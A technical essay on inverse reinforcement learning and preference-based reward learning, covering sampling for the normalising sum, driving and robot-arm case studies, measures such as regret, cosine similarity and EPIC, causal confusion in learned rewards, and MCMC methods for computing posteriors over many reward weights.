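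"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" used 22 features, such as road type, speed limit and kind of turn, to learn the preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and about 1,850 trips were enough for training. For 53% of the 7,403 test trips, the predicted route shared at least 90% of its distance with the real one, compared with 43% for a simple estimate of the fastest route. To reduce computation, the method summed over only reasonably good routes when calculating each route's probability.

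A car's movements within its lane do not form a graph like this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) analyses a highway game in which 47 people chose one of five actions every 0.2 seconds. There are 244 million possible sequences of actions over 2.4 seconds, and about 6 × 10¹⁶ over 4.8 seconds. Storing one sum per situation doesn't help much either, because the game describes each situation with 11 numbers, and a table with 20 possible values for each number would have 2 × 10¹⁴ entries.

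The number of reward weights has little effect on this computation. Each extra weight only adds one more average to the gradient, whereas the table grows 20 times as large with each number added to the description of the situation. A robot with many joints and three reward weights can therefore require more computation than a route planner with thousands of weights.

With continuous steering and acceleration, the sum becomes an integral over all trajectories, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes it. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this the main computational challenge of maximum-entropy IRL. The usual solution is to estimate it from M sampled trajectories:

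Z(w) ≈ (1/M) · Σ exp(w·φ(τᵢ)) / q(τᵢ),

where q(τ) is the probability that the sampler generates τ. Dividing by q corrects for trajectories that the sampler generates too often.

### How bad samples bias the weights

Suppose a driver takes A, B, C and D equally often, which shows no preference, but the sampler generates C three times as often as each of the others. If the algorithm doesn't divide by q, the samples' average features at w = 0 are (3.67, 2.0), while the driver's are (3, 2.5). The gradient is then (−0.67, 0.5), so the algorithm wrongly learns that the driver dislikes speed and likes distance. Dividing by q removes this error.

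The correction can't account for trajectories that are missing from the sample. Suppose a driver demonstrates A, with features (4, 2) for speed and distance from other cars, and the only alternative in the sample is B, with (2, 3). Starting from zero, the algorithm moves the weights in the direction (2, −1), as if the driver enjoyed being close to other cars. A car with these weights would choose a trajectory missing from the sample, C, which is faster and closer to other cars than A. Once C is in the sample, A can be the most likely trajectory only if the weight on distance is positive, and between one and two times the weight on speed.

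Samples near the demonstration are especially likely to cause this problem, because they rarely include the bad trajectories that the person was avoiding. Drawing more samples from the same small region doesn't help.

Exact computation avoids the problem where it is possible. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an exact algorithm learned rewards better than approximate ones and handled a large dataset of driver behaviour. For continuous driving, *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) used a motion planner to generate long, feasible trajectories that take other drivers into account. Its method predicted driving more accurately than two earlier IRL algorithms on recordings of real traffic.

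### Recent driving models

Recent work on driving still relies on sampling. *HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) sorts recorded drivers into aggressive, normal and cautious groups by how closely they follow other cars and how fast they approach them, then learns a separate set of weights for each group. This triples the number of weights, and each set is learned from only part of the data.

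Wang and colleagues replace the normalising sum with a sum over a limited number of smooth trajectories that start from the same state as the real one. Their formula counts each trajectory equally, without dividing by q, so the learned weights depend on how the trajectories were generated. Each trajectory's forward position is a fourth-degree polynomial in time, so the car can switch between braking and accelerating at most twice. A driver in stop-and-go traffic may switch more often and have no close match in the sample.

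In tests of generalisation, simulated cars trained on the learned rewards reached their goals in 91% of cases and collided in 7%. These results depend on the whole system, including two further stages of training, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the weights are.

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) fits a much smaller reward and reports more about the fit. Ten pairs of people drove motorised chairs along corridors while talking, for 409 minutes in total. The reward has eight terms, including speed, acceleration, the distance between the two vehicles, and progress along the route. Most terms penalise departures from a preferred value that was set separately.

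The planner considers a finite set of short candidate trajectories, so the normalising sum runs over these. The candidate closest to what the driver did in the next three seconds counts as the driver's choice. Morales and Ferreri fitted the weights to 900 such choices, more than 100 per weight. They took a quarter of the choices from moments when the vehicle was moving slowly, because drivers were almost always at cruising speed and the choices would otherwise have contained no information on how bad it is to stand still.

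The typical probability of the driver's choice, converted from the average log-likelihood, was 0.8% by chance, 2.3% with equal weights and 3.5% with the fitted weights. Equal weights gave about 70% of the fitted weights' improvement over chance in log-likelihood, so most of the predictive power came from the choice of features, their scales and their preferred values. The fit was almost as good for pairs of drivers left out of the training data, so overfitting was not a problem with eight weights.

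Covering the possible movements was harder. In a test on 300 recorded moments, even the best candidate ended an average of 1.06 metres from the driver's position three seconds later, although the median was 0.26 metres. The candidates are simple arcs, which can't represent slowing down and then moving in behind the other vehicle, so a driver who did that was assigned a different choice.

Morales and Ferreri also changed several fitted weights before using them. Fitting to single moments can't reveal problems that build up over a whole drive, such as the vehicles repeatedly swapping sides or spinning in place. In simulation, the resulting pair of vehicles rode side by side more of the time than the human drivers did.

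But it kept a sideways distance of about 1.16 metres, while people alternated between two formations, one at 0.65 metres and the other at 1.41. The reward has only one preferred distance, so no choice of weights could reproduce both formations. Adding a second formation would also require a rule for switching between the two, which the data do not provide.

### Thirty-seven features on a robot arm

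*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) uses 37 features for a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which has to reach a target without hitting four boxes. Sixteen features measure how close each of four parts of the arm comes to each box, and three measure the distance to the target, the arm's movement and the control effort. All of these 19 features except control effort are used again for the final position, which adds 18 more. The features are costs, so the arm moves to minimise their weighted sum.

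The algorithm needs one demonstration. It starts with small equal weights and computes the best trajectory for them. It then changes the weights to make the demonstration more likely than this trajectory, computes the best trajectory for the new weights, and repeats. It accepts a change only if the new trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or cost. Otherwise, it tries a smaller step.

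This addresses the problem of missing trajectories. Early in training, the arm moved straight towards the target and hit the boxes, which produced the bad examples needed to learn to avoid the boxes. The two earlier methods, PI²-IRL and IS-IRL, started with 20 slightly disturbed copies of the demonstration, none of which went through a box. The table compares the cost of each method's final behaviour under the true weights with the lowest possible cost.

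| Method | Trajectories sampled | Same task | Boxes and target moved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrdad and colleagues | 14 | 14% above the best | 100% above | 22 s |
| IS-IRL | 55 | 18% above | 116% above | 51 s |
| PI²-IRL | 20 | Never reached the target | Never reached the target | 100 s |

Mehrdad and colleagues limited every weight to between 0 and 1 for all three methods. The lower limit is 0 because every feature is a cost, and the upper limit keeps one group of weights from overwhelming the others. If the demonstration stays well clear of a box, its cost for that box is zero. Raising the box's weight then makes every trajectory that comes near the box less likely and never makes the demonstration less likely, so nothing in the data limits the weight. Without the upper limit, IS-IRL put so much weight on avoiding boxes that the arm did not move at all.

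To set such a limit, a designer has to know the right scale for the weights, which becomes harder as features in different units are added. The demonstration here was also generated with the same planner and the same 37 features, so it contained no human error and the feature list was complete. The experiment shows that learning 37 weights need not require many samples, but not that a single human demonstration would be enough.

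The method also did not recover the true weights. When the boxes and target moved, the cost of its behaviour under those weights was twice the lowest possible. Oddly, the learned weights avoided a collision in the new layout, while the true weights, which the researchers had tuned for the original layout, produced one.

### Hundreds of millions of weights in Google Maps

The largest published case is in route planning. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) trained a reward with 360 million parameters on 110 million trips, on a map with 200 million states. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review from August 2026, still cites it as the representative example of IRL at this scale.

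Nearly all of the 360 million parameters are corrections for individual stretches of road, one for each, rather than separate human concerns. The map lists only a modest number of properties for each road, such as travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. The table compares versions of the reward for car trips in nine test cities, all with the paper's own learning algorithm, but the number of parameters is for the whole world.

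| Reward | Parameters | Routes predicted exactly | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time and hand-set penalties | — | 42.7% | — |
| Weighted sum of road properties | 3,900 | 45.5% | 3.9 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 3.6 |
| One weight per stretch of road | 360 million | 49.3% | 26.7 |
| Neural network plus one weight per stretch | 360 million | 50.3% | 2.9 |

Going from 3,900 parameters to 360 million raised the share of correct routes by about five percentage points. With separate road weights alone, the model's top route was correct more often than with the simple weighted sum, but the model assigned much lower probabilities to the routes people took. So even here, a reward that is good for choosing a route can be bad for predicting how likely each route is. Adding the neural network fixed the low probabilities.

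Some of the improvement came from compensating for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large bonus for this road, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. The bonus improves the directions but doesn't represent anyone's preference.

Learning this many weights from only about one trip for every three was possible partly because each trip covers many stretches of road. If a trip covers 100, each stretch appears in about 30 trips on average, though busy roads appear far more often than quiet ones. Training also started from the hand-tuned reward and penalised large corrections, so a road with little data could keep a sensible default.

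The weights for distant streets are also largely independent. A trip in Cairo provides no information about a street in Manila. Google's researchers divided the world into regions, assigned each trip to only one, and trained a separate model for each region. They found almost no relationship between a region's size and its model's accuracy. Adding streets in another city therefore adds weights without making the existing ones harder to estimate. In Driver, by contrast, every feature can matter in every comparison.

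The road graph made the normalising sum manageable, but training still took a total of 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines. Simplifying the graph made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no change in accuracy. The researchers also tried considering all possible routes only for the first ten steps from each point on a trip, then assuming that the driver would take the best route to the destination. This was faster and slightly more accurate than the full maximum-entropy calculation. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering alternatives nearby and approximating further ahead.

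Finally, the project counted a route as correct if it matched the one the driver took. By this measure, worldwide accuracy for car trips rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The project did not have to find anyone's true weights, because any weights that produced the right routes were good enough.

The drivers' routes are also an imperfect measure of what they want. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that the platform selected the routes in the data, so they may not reveal the population's preferences. All the trips came from people using the app's navigation. Someone who follows its directions without thinking demonstrates the app's existing reward at least as much as their own, and more trips of this kind would not separate the two rewards.

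## Must the weights be accurate for the behaviour to be good?

The weights that Google learned for individual roads gave good directions, although some of them represented nobody's preferences. This is possible because a planner uses the weights only to rank trajectories, and very different weights can put the same trajectory first. The errors may still matter if the machine has to choose between trajectories it has not faced before.

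### Why different weights choose the same route

Suppose a traveller can take three routes to work.

| Route | Minutes | Toll in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 20 | 10 |
| Main road | 25 | 5 |
| Back road | 41 | 1 |

The main road takes 5 minutes longer than the motorway and saves €5, so it is better for anyone who values a minute at less than €1. It is also 16 minutes faster than the back road and costs €4 more, so it is better than the back road for anyone who values a minute at more than €0.25. Anyone who values a minute at between €0.25 and €1 should therefore take the main road. If the weights on time and money sum to 1, this range corresponds to a weight on time between 0.2 and 0.5.

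Suppose the traveller's true weights are 0.4 per minute and 0.6 per euro. The weighted costs are then 14 for the motorway, 13 for the main road and 17 for the back road. An algorithm that estimates (0.22, 0.78) picks the main road, so its regret is zero. An algorithm that estimates (0.52, 0.48) picks the motorway, so its regret is 1. The second estimate leads to a worse choice even though its cosine similarity with the true weights is higher (0.97 against 0.95), because it lies across the boundary where the best route changes from the main road to the motorway.

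*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) describes this pattern in general. When a planner chooses from a finite set of trajectories, the reward it earns stays constant as the estimated weights change, then jumps when another trajectory becomes the best. The reward can also stay constant over a range of weights when movement is continuous. For example, a robot going round an obstacle takes the tightest detour for a range of weights, and switches to the other side only when the weight on path length is high enough.

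With N possible trajectories, there are at most N such regions of weights, however many features there are. The mobile robot with 19 weights had at most 32 paths to choose from. Finding the right region out of 32 takes at least 5 perfect answers, while estimating 19 weights to within 0.1 takes at least 60.

Weights in the same region can also differ more as features are added. Suppose five perpendicular boundaries enclose the region where one trajectory is best, so that the region contains 1/32 of all directions. Two random weight vectors from this region have an average cosine similarity of 0.70 if there are 5 weights, 0.17 if there are 19, and 0.03 if there are 100. The boundaries restrict only five directions, and the weights can vary freely in all the others. With a long feature list, an algorithm can choose the best trajectory even if the cosine similarity between its weights and the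 true weights is close to zero.

### What counts as a high cosine similarity?

A cosine similarity of 0.5 is one standard deviation above the mean for random guesses when there are 4 weights, and five when there are 100. If we rotate the space so that the true weight vector lies along the first axis, the cosine similarity of a random guess is the first entry of a random unit vector. This entry is distributed symmetrically about 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d entries sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the standard deviation of the first entry is 1/√d.

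| Weights | Standard deviation | Chance that a random guess exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 4% |
| 19 | 0.23 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 in 20 million |

In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) make precise the folklore that random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

This affects how to interpret the sweep from 4 to 32 weights, where the best method's average fell from 0.93 to 0.52. If the true weights pointed in random directions, a random guess would reach 0.93 with 4 weights about 1% of the time, but 0.52 with 32 weights only about 0.1% of the time. By this standard, the method learned more in total with 32 weights but less about each one.

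The baseline cosine similarity is much higher when weights cannot be negative. If every weight is a random number between 0 and 1, the product of two independent weights averages 1/4 and the square of one averages 1/3. For long lists, the cosine similarity of two unrelated vectors is therefore close to (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75, and even with 4 weights it is just under 0.8. Guessing that all the weights are equal gives about 0.87 without asking any questions. A result of 0.85 for such weights therefore shows no learning, although it would be excellent for 19 weights that can have either sign.

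Cosine similarity also depends on the units of the features. If the traveller's time is measured in hours instead of minutes, each weight on time becomes 60 times as large and dominates its vector. Both estimates in the route example then have a cosine similarity above 0.999, although they still choose the same two routes as before. Scores are comparable only between experiments that scale their features the same way.

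### Do good scores carry over to new situations?

In 2020, Wilde and colleagues tested whether regret in one traffic scene predicts regret in others. They created 40 simulated people for Driver, with 200 estimates of each person's weights, and computed the best trajectory for every estimate. They then made five new scenes by moving the other car's starting position. The table shows how strongly two scores from the original scene correlated with regret in the new ones.

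| Task | Regret in training | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Driver (4 features) | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Extended Driver (12) | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile robot (19) | No correlation | No correlation |

The error in the weights predicted regret well only when it was tiny. In Driver, estimates with a cosine similarity above 0.98 led to no regret in any scene, but below that the regret varied widely.

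Neither score worked for the mobile robot because most of its features are local, like the road weights in Google Maps. A trip through the east wing gives no information about penalties in the west wing. Transfer therefore depends on whether new situations use the same features, which is less likely when there are many local features.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora give a more pessimistic picture. In one example, a vehicle with a limited turning circle trades path length against jerk, and the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true weights. For one destination, (0.4, 0.6) gives a path 1% worse than the best one, and (0.6, 0.4) gives a path 9% worse. For another destination, (0.4, 0.6) gives a path 5% worse than the best one, and (0.6, 0.4) gives the best path.

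They also prove two worst-case theorems:

- **Weights to reward:** however close the cosine similarity is to 1, as long as it is below 1, the regret can be arbitrarily large.
- **Training to test:** even if the estimate earns nearly all of the possible reward in training, there are test situations in which its share can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The theorem about weights requires trajectories whose features can differ without limit. Let Δ be the features of the best trajectory minus those of the chosen one, and θ the angle between the true and learned weights. The learned weights rate the chosen trajectory at least as highly as the best one, so the part of w that points along them cannot add to the regret if θ is below 90°. Only the perpendicular part is left, which gives

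regret ≤ ‖w‖ · sin θ · ‖Δ‖.

For the traveller who ends up on the motorway, the right side of the inequality is 0.72 × 0.24 × 7.1 = 1.2, and the actual regret is 1. A few seconds of driving can change the features by only a limited amount, so a cosine similarity very close to 1 guarantees low regret in practice. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, sin θ is already 0.44 and the guarantee is weak.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested ordinary cases by drawing 100 random weight vectors for each of three tasks and treating each vector as an estimate of the others. They repeated this for 1,000 combinations of a simulated person and a situation. The table shows the average correlations, where "reward" means the share of the best possible reward.

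| Task | Features | Cosine similarity and reward | Reward in training and in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle with limited turning | 3 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driver | 4 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Robot arm serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Results varied widely around these averages. In Driver, the correlation between cosine similarity and reward ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. In some scenes, almost any weights produced good driving, so even a poor estimate earned a high reward. The number of features made no visible difference, but differences between the three unrelated tasks could have hidden its effect.

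In Driver, the correlation between reward in training and reward in testing was much lower in the later experiment than in 2020, at 0.48 instead of 0.92. One likely reason is that the 2020 experiment gave its simulated people weights of either sign, so many pairs of people would disagree on whether a feature is good or bad. An estimate with the wrong sign on an important feature leads to bad driving in every scene, which raises the correlation. In the later experiment all weights were positive, so only subtler errors remained. Those are also the errors that matter after a reasonable number of questions, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

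### When good behaviour hides wrong weights

If the main road is closed, the traveller should take the motorway, which costs 14, instead of the back road, which costs 17. The estimate (0.22, 0.78), which had zero regret before, now leads to the back road. The estimate (0.52, 0.48), which led to the wrong route before, now leads to the motorway. Someone who tested the two estimates only with the main road open would have kept the one that fails when it closes.

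A similar problem arises when the situation stays the same but the machine has to learn its behaviour again. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, studied a maze in which a moving point has to get round a wall. An IRL method trained a reward and a policy together, and the policy scored −5.4 on the true reward, nearly as good as the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward itself. But a new policy trained from scratch on the learned reward scored only −27.3, because the learned reward was adequate near the first policy's path but misleading elsewhere. New policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored −5.6, and they still did well after the wall moved.

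Comparisons do not always prevent this. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated running robot with rewards learned from comparisons of its own attempts. With the same total number of comparisons, giving the robot more practice between rounds of comparisons improved its final behaviour, but new robots trained from scratch on the learned reward did worse. This is probably because a skilled robot produces mostly good attempts, so comparing them gives little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good.

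In a small grid world with two rooms, the same researchers found that a single neural network sometimes assigned a high reward to places the first agent had rarely visited, and new agents went there. Averaging the rewards learned by five networks solved the problem, because the networks made different mistakes that partly cancelled out.

### Correlated and irrelevant features

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) was the first systematic study of how such errors arise in preference learning. "Causal confusion" means that the learned reward depends on something that merely accompanies what the person wants. Tien, He and colleagues trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 simulated comparisons per task, then trained robots on these rewards.

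| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards were higher for the failed behaviour than for the successful behaviour, so the rewards were at fault, not the robots' training. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the reward favoured moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head. In the reaching task, the arm learned to spin because fast movement correlated slightly with high reward in the training data.

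Irrelevant features made this worse in the reaching task. Eight of the 13 numbers describing the arm had no effect on the true reward, and performance fell almost linearly with the number of them left in. Removing irrelevant features did not help the feeding robot, because its main error involved a feature that did affect the true reward. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching.

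A weighted sum can fail in the same way. Suppose a person cares only about the size of a box, and in every comparison the larger box is also the red one. The answers determine only the sum of the weights on size and redness. A prior that treats all features alike then splits the weight equally between them, and the learned reward predicts every answer correctly. But if a new comparison has a larger blue box and a smaller red one, the two weights cancel and the boxes receive equal reward.

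If k features, such as shininess and position on the table, always accompany size, then size gets only 1/(k + 1) of the weight. If all k features then reverse their relationship to size, the learned reward prefers the smaller box when k is 2 or more. The cosine similarity with the true weights is 1/√(k + 1), or 0.5 for k = 3. A longer feature list therefore gives the algorithm more ways to make correct choices based on the wrong features, which is how variance inflation shows up in behaviour.

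Later work found that better question selection did not solve the problem. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six grid-world tasks with misleading cues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that stops rippling whenever the agent stops, whether or not it has reached the goal. Choosing comparisons by information gain or volume removal was often no better than standard preference learning. Their own method, which places each new trajectory in a complete ranking of the earlier ones, scored higher on average in most tasks, but with five runs per task, the statistical evidence for it is modest.

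Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested nearly the same case as the red box. A simulated arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, whose size and colour always went together in training. When the colours were swapped, accuracy fell from 95% to 60% for a reward based on positions and other measurements, and from 87% to 17% for one based on images. The 17% accuracy means that the image-based reward depended mostly on colour. Adding the stated reason for each choice, that the cube was larger, raised accuracy on the swapped cubes to 82% and 71% respectively. The reasons were generated automatically and were always correct, whereas real explanations would sometimes be wrong.

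### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Testing behaviour in every possible situation is impossible, and training a policy for each test is slow. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a two-step method for comparing two reward functions directly.

EPIC removes differences between rewards that can never affect which policy is best. For example, a designer can give a robot a bonus for moving closer to its goal and an equal penalty for moving away, adjusted for how much future rewards count. This "potential shaping" changes the individual rewards but not the best policy, because the bonuses and penalties cancel over a trip. EPIC converts each reward to a standard form that is the same with or without shaping.

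The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of movements, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for rewards that agree up to scale and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues also tested a simpler distance that correlates the total rewards of whole trajectories. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, this correlation is

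ρ = wᵀΣw′ / √(wᵀΣw · w′ᵀΣw′),

where w and w′ are the true and learned weights and Σ is the feature covariance matrix. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, ρ is simply the cosine similarity. Otherwise it counts errors in proportion to how much they affect rewards. Adding 10 to all three final-lane weights in Driver can ruin the cosine similarity but leaves ρ unchanged. Switching from minutes to hours has no effect on ρ either.

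Both ρ and the distance depend on the chosen trajectories, because Σ comes from them. For the box whose size and redness always vary together, the half-and-half weights give ρ = 1 and a distance of 0. If size and redness vary independently, ρ falls to 0.71 and the distance rises to 0.38.

EPIC has the same weakness. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage, which is correct everywhere except at one spot far from the goal, where it is too high. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's movements, 0.017 on random movements and 0.40 on a mixture of the two. A policy trained on Mirage did very badly. Tien and colleagues saw EPIC rankings reverse when the data changed. In the feeding task, a reward trained on noisy answers was closer to the true reward than one trained on clean answers when measured on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from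 it on the movements that the trained robots made (0.164 against 0.130).

With suitable coverage, a small EPIC distance does limit regret, even in environments where nobody has tested the reward. The bound is

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. K is large if the best policies often make movements that are rare in the coverage distribution. The factor of 16 makes the bound loose, so it is more useful as a reason to choose broad coverage than as a forecast. In the maze, rewards with smaller distances did lead to better policies, including after the wall moved. A large distance does not prove that behaviour will be bad, since in some environments the wrong weights do no harm.

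### Measures for real people

Like cosine similarity and regret, EPIC requires the true reward, which is unknown for real people. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking a reward implies. It is 1 if they agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. When there are no ties, it equals twice the prediction accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 80% gives 0.6. It therefore has the same weakness as prediction accuracy: a reward based on colour gets a perfect score if the larger box is red in every pair.

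The coefficient can still help people who set weights by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 specialists tuned eight reward weights for a lunar lander to match an expert's choices. Six saw the coefficient after every change, and landers trained on their final weights reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts. The other five saw only the reward of each trajectory, and their landers reached the pad in 20% of attempts. The groups were very small, and the reported spread for the group of five is what would result if one person's lander always reached the pad and the other four never did.

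### Which measure suits which purpose?

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in a known situation | Regret in that situation | Says little about other situations |
| Good behaviour in varied situations | Average and worst regret over many test situations | Include situations where the usual best option is unavailable |
| Finding out what a person cares about | Cosine similarity, or the error in each weight | Put features on a common scale and report what a guess would score |
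| Comparing rewards without training policies | EPIC | Cover both good and bad behaviour |
| Predicting a real person's choices | Accuracy on new comparisons | Include pairs that break the usual correlations |

When a reward has many features, regret over varied test situations is usually the most informative measure, because cosine similarity penalises weight errors that may never affect behaviour. If other machines will reuse the reward, the evaluation should include a policy trained on it from scratch.

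Wilde and Alonso-Mora also suggest that an algorithm could pick, from all the weights that do equally well in training, those with the best worst-case result in other situations. Suppose it knows only that the traveller takes the main road, so the weight on time lies between 0.2 and 0.5. If the main road closes, an algorithm using a weight below 0.3 would choose the back road, which could be up to 6 worse for the traveller than the motorway. With a weight above 0.3, it would choose the motorway, which could be at most 3 worse than the back road. The algorithm should therefore pick a weight between 0.3 and 0.5, even though the traveller's choices so far fit 0.25 just as well.

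## How can uncertainty be computed over hundreds or thousands of weights?

We could choose a safe weight for the traveller, between 0.3 and 0.5, because we knew the whole range of weights that fitted their choices, not just a single best estimate. Active query selection also needs the whole posterior, since the information gain of a question is an average over it. With many weights, computing the posterior can take longer than collecting the answers.

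The width of the posterior depends on the answers, and more computation only lets a machine approximate that posterior more closely. A faster computer can't extract more information about 19 weights from ten answers. Collecting more answers narrows the posterior but makes it slower to compute.

With very few weights, a program can calculate the posterior on a grid. At ten values per weight, the grid has 10,000 points for 4 weights but 10¹⁹ for 19, so most methods draw random samples from the posterior instead.

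### Sampling one step at a time

Metropolis–Hastings is the classic method of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples by wandering through the space of weights. It starts at some weight vector w and repeats three steps:

1. Add a small random change to every weight, which gives a proposal w′.
2. Multiply the prior probability of w′ by the probability of all the person's answers under w′, and divide by the same product for w. Call the result r.
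3. Move to w′ with probability r, or always if r is above 1. Otherwise stay at w and record it again.

In the hand-worked update, the passenger's choice of B over A had a probability of 0.73 under the cautious weights and 0.40 under the balanced ones. The sampler therefore accepts a proposed move from cautious to balanced 55% of the time and always accepts the reverse move. In the long run, it spends 55% as much time at balanced as at cautious, which matches the ratio of their posterior probabilities, 0.32 to 0.58.

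The sampler never needs the total that makes the posterior sum to 1, because it cancels in the ratio.

### Why more weights slow the sampler down

Each step of the sampler changes every weight at once. On average, each change moves its weight slightly away from the well-supported values, and these small losses in probability multiply, so with many weights the sampler rejects nearly every large step. It accepts small steps more often, but successive samples are then almost the same.

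*General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* gives the best step size for a large number, d, of independent weights. The standard deviation of each proposed change should be about 2.38/√d times the width of the posterior, and the sampler then accepts about 23% of proposals. The table applies this to a normal posterior that is equally wide in every direction. Its last column, about 3d, follows from the paper's formula for the sampler's speed.

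| Weights | Proposals accepted if steps are as wide as the posterior | Best step, relative to the width | Steps per independent sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 1.2 | 12 |
| 19 | 4% | 0.55 | 57 |
| 100 | 1 in 400,000 | 0.24 | 300 |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 0.075 | 3,000 |

Each step also takes longer with more weights, because computing the probability of n answers takes about n·d multiplications. With ten answers per weight, a step takes about 10d² multiplications, and an independent sample takes about 3d steps, or 30d³ multiplications. At ten billion multiplications per second, drawing 1,000 independent samples takes 3 seconds with 100 weights and 50 minutes with 1,000. An active learner has to redraw the samples after every answer or batch of answers.

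These figures apply once the sampler has reached the well-supported region. *Diffusion limits of the random walk Metropolis algorithm in high dimensions* (2010) also finds that the number of steps grows in proportion to d, again not counting the time needed to reach that region.

Correlated features slow the sampler further. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 and the answers outweigh the prior, the posterior has about 19 times as much variance in its widest direction as in its narrowest. The sampler's steps must be small enough for the narrowest direction, so it needs many steps to cross the widest.

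*Explicit convergence bounds for Metropolis Markov chains* (Andrieu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) derived the first explicit bounds on how fast the influence of this sampler's starting point fades, with the correct 1/d dependence. *Spectral Gap of Metropolis Algorithms for Non-smooth Distributions under Isoperimetry* (2026) gives the rate as 1/(d·κ), where κ is the ratio of the log-posterior's largest curvature to its smallest, which is 19 in this example. This rate is the best possible for smooth posteriors whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere. The Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum and a normal prior gives such a posterior, but a neural network generally doesn't.

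The sampler can partly avoid this slowdown by taking longer steps in the directions where the posterior is wide. *Quantifying the effectiveness of linear preconditioning in Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2023) proves that, under suitable conditions, this rescaling helps if the initial κ is large enough.

Using the gradient of the posterior also helps, because proposals then tend to move towards better-supported weights. According to *Optimal scaling for the transient phase of Metropolis Hastings algorithms* (2012), the number of steps then grows only with the cube root of d, so a thousand times as many weights need about ten times as many steps.

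### When every proposal requires a plan

Bayesian IRL samples reward weights from their posterior distribution given the demonstrations. It usually assumes that a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the total reward the person can still collect after taking that action. To compute Q for a proposed set of weights, the algorithm has to find the best behaviour under those weights.

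Drawing 1,000 independent samples of 19 weights takes about 57,000 proposals. If a planner needs one second per proposal, the sampling takes about 16 hours. With comparisons, the same number of proposals takes seconds, because the two trajectories in each comparison are already given and the algorithm only has to add up their rewards.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid planning by reversing the calculation. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes values of Q and works out the reward from them:

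reward now = Q now − γ × (expected best Q at the next step),

where γ is again how much each step counts relative to the one before. If an action has a Q of 10, the best Q at the next step is 8 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. This takes one subtraction, while going from rewards to Q means solving the whole planning problem.

One experiment timed three samplers on grid worlds with a separate reward for each cell: PolicyWalk, which is the original Bayesian IRL sampler, ValueWalk, and an intermediate version. The intermediate version plans for each proposal, like PolicyWalk, but uses gradients to choose its steps, like ValueWalk.

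| Reward weights | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with gradients | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.0 s | 4.2 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246 s | 18 s | 0.77 s |

The times are per independent sample. With 144 weights, better steps improved mixing and made sampling 13 times as fast, and avoiding repeated planning made it another 24 times as fast.

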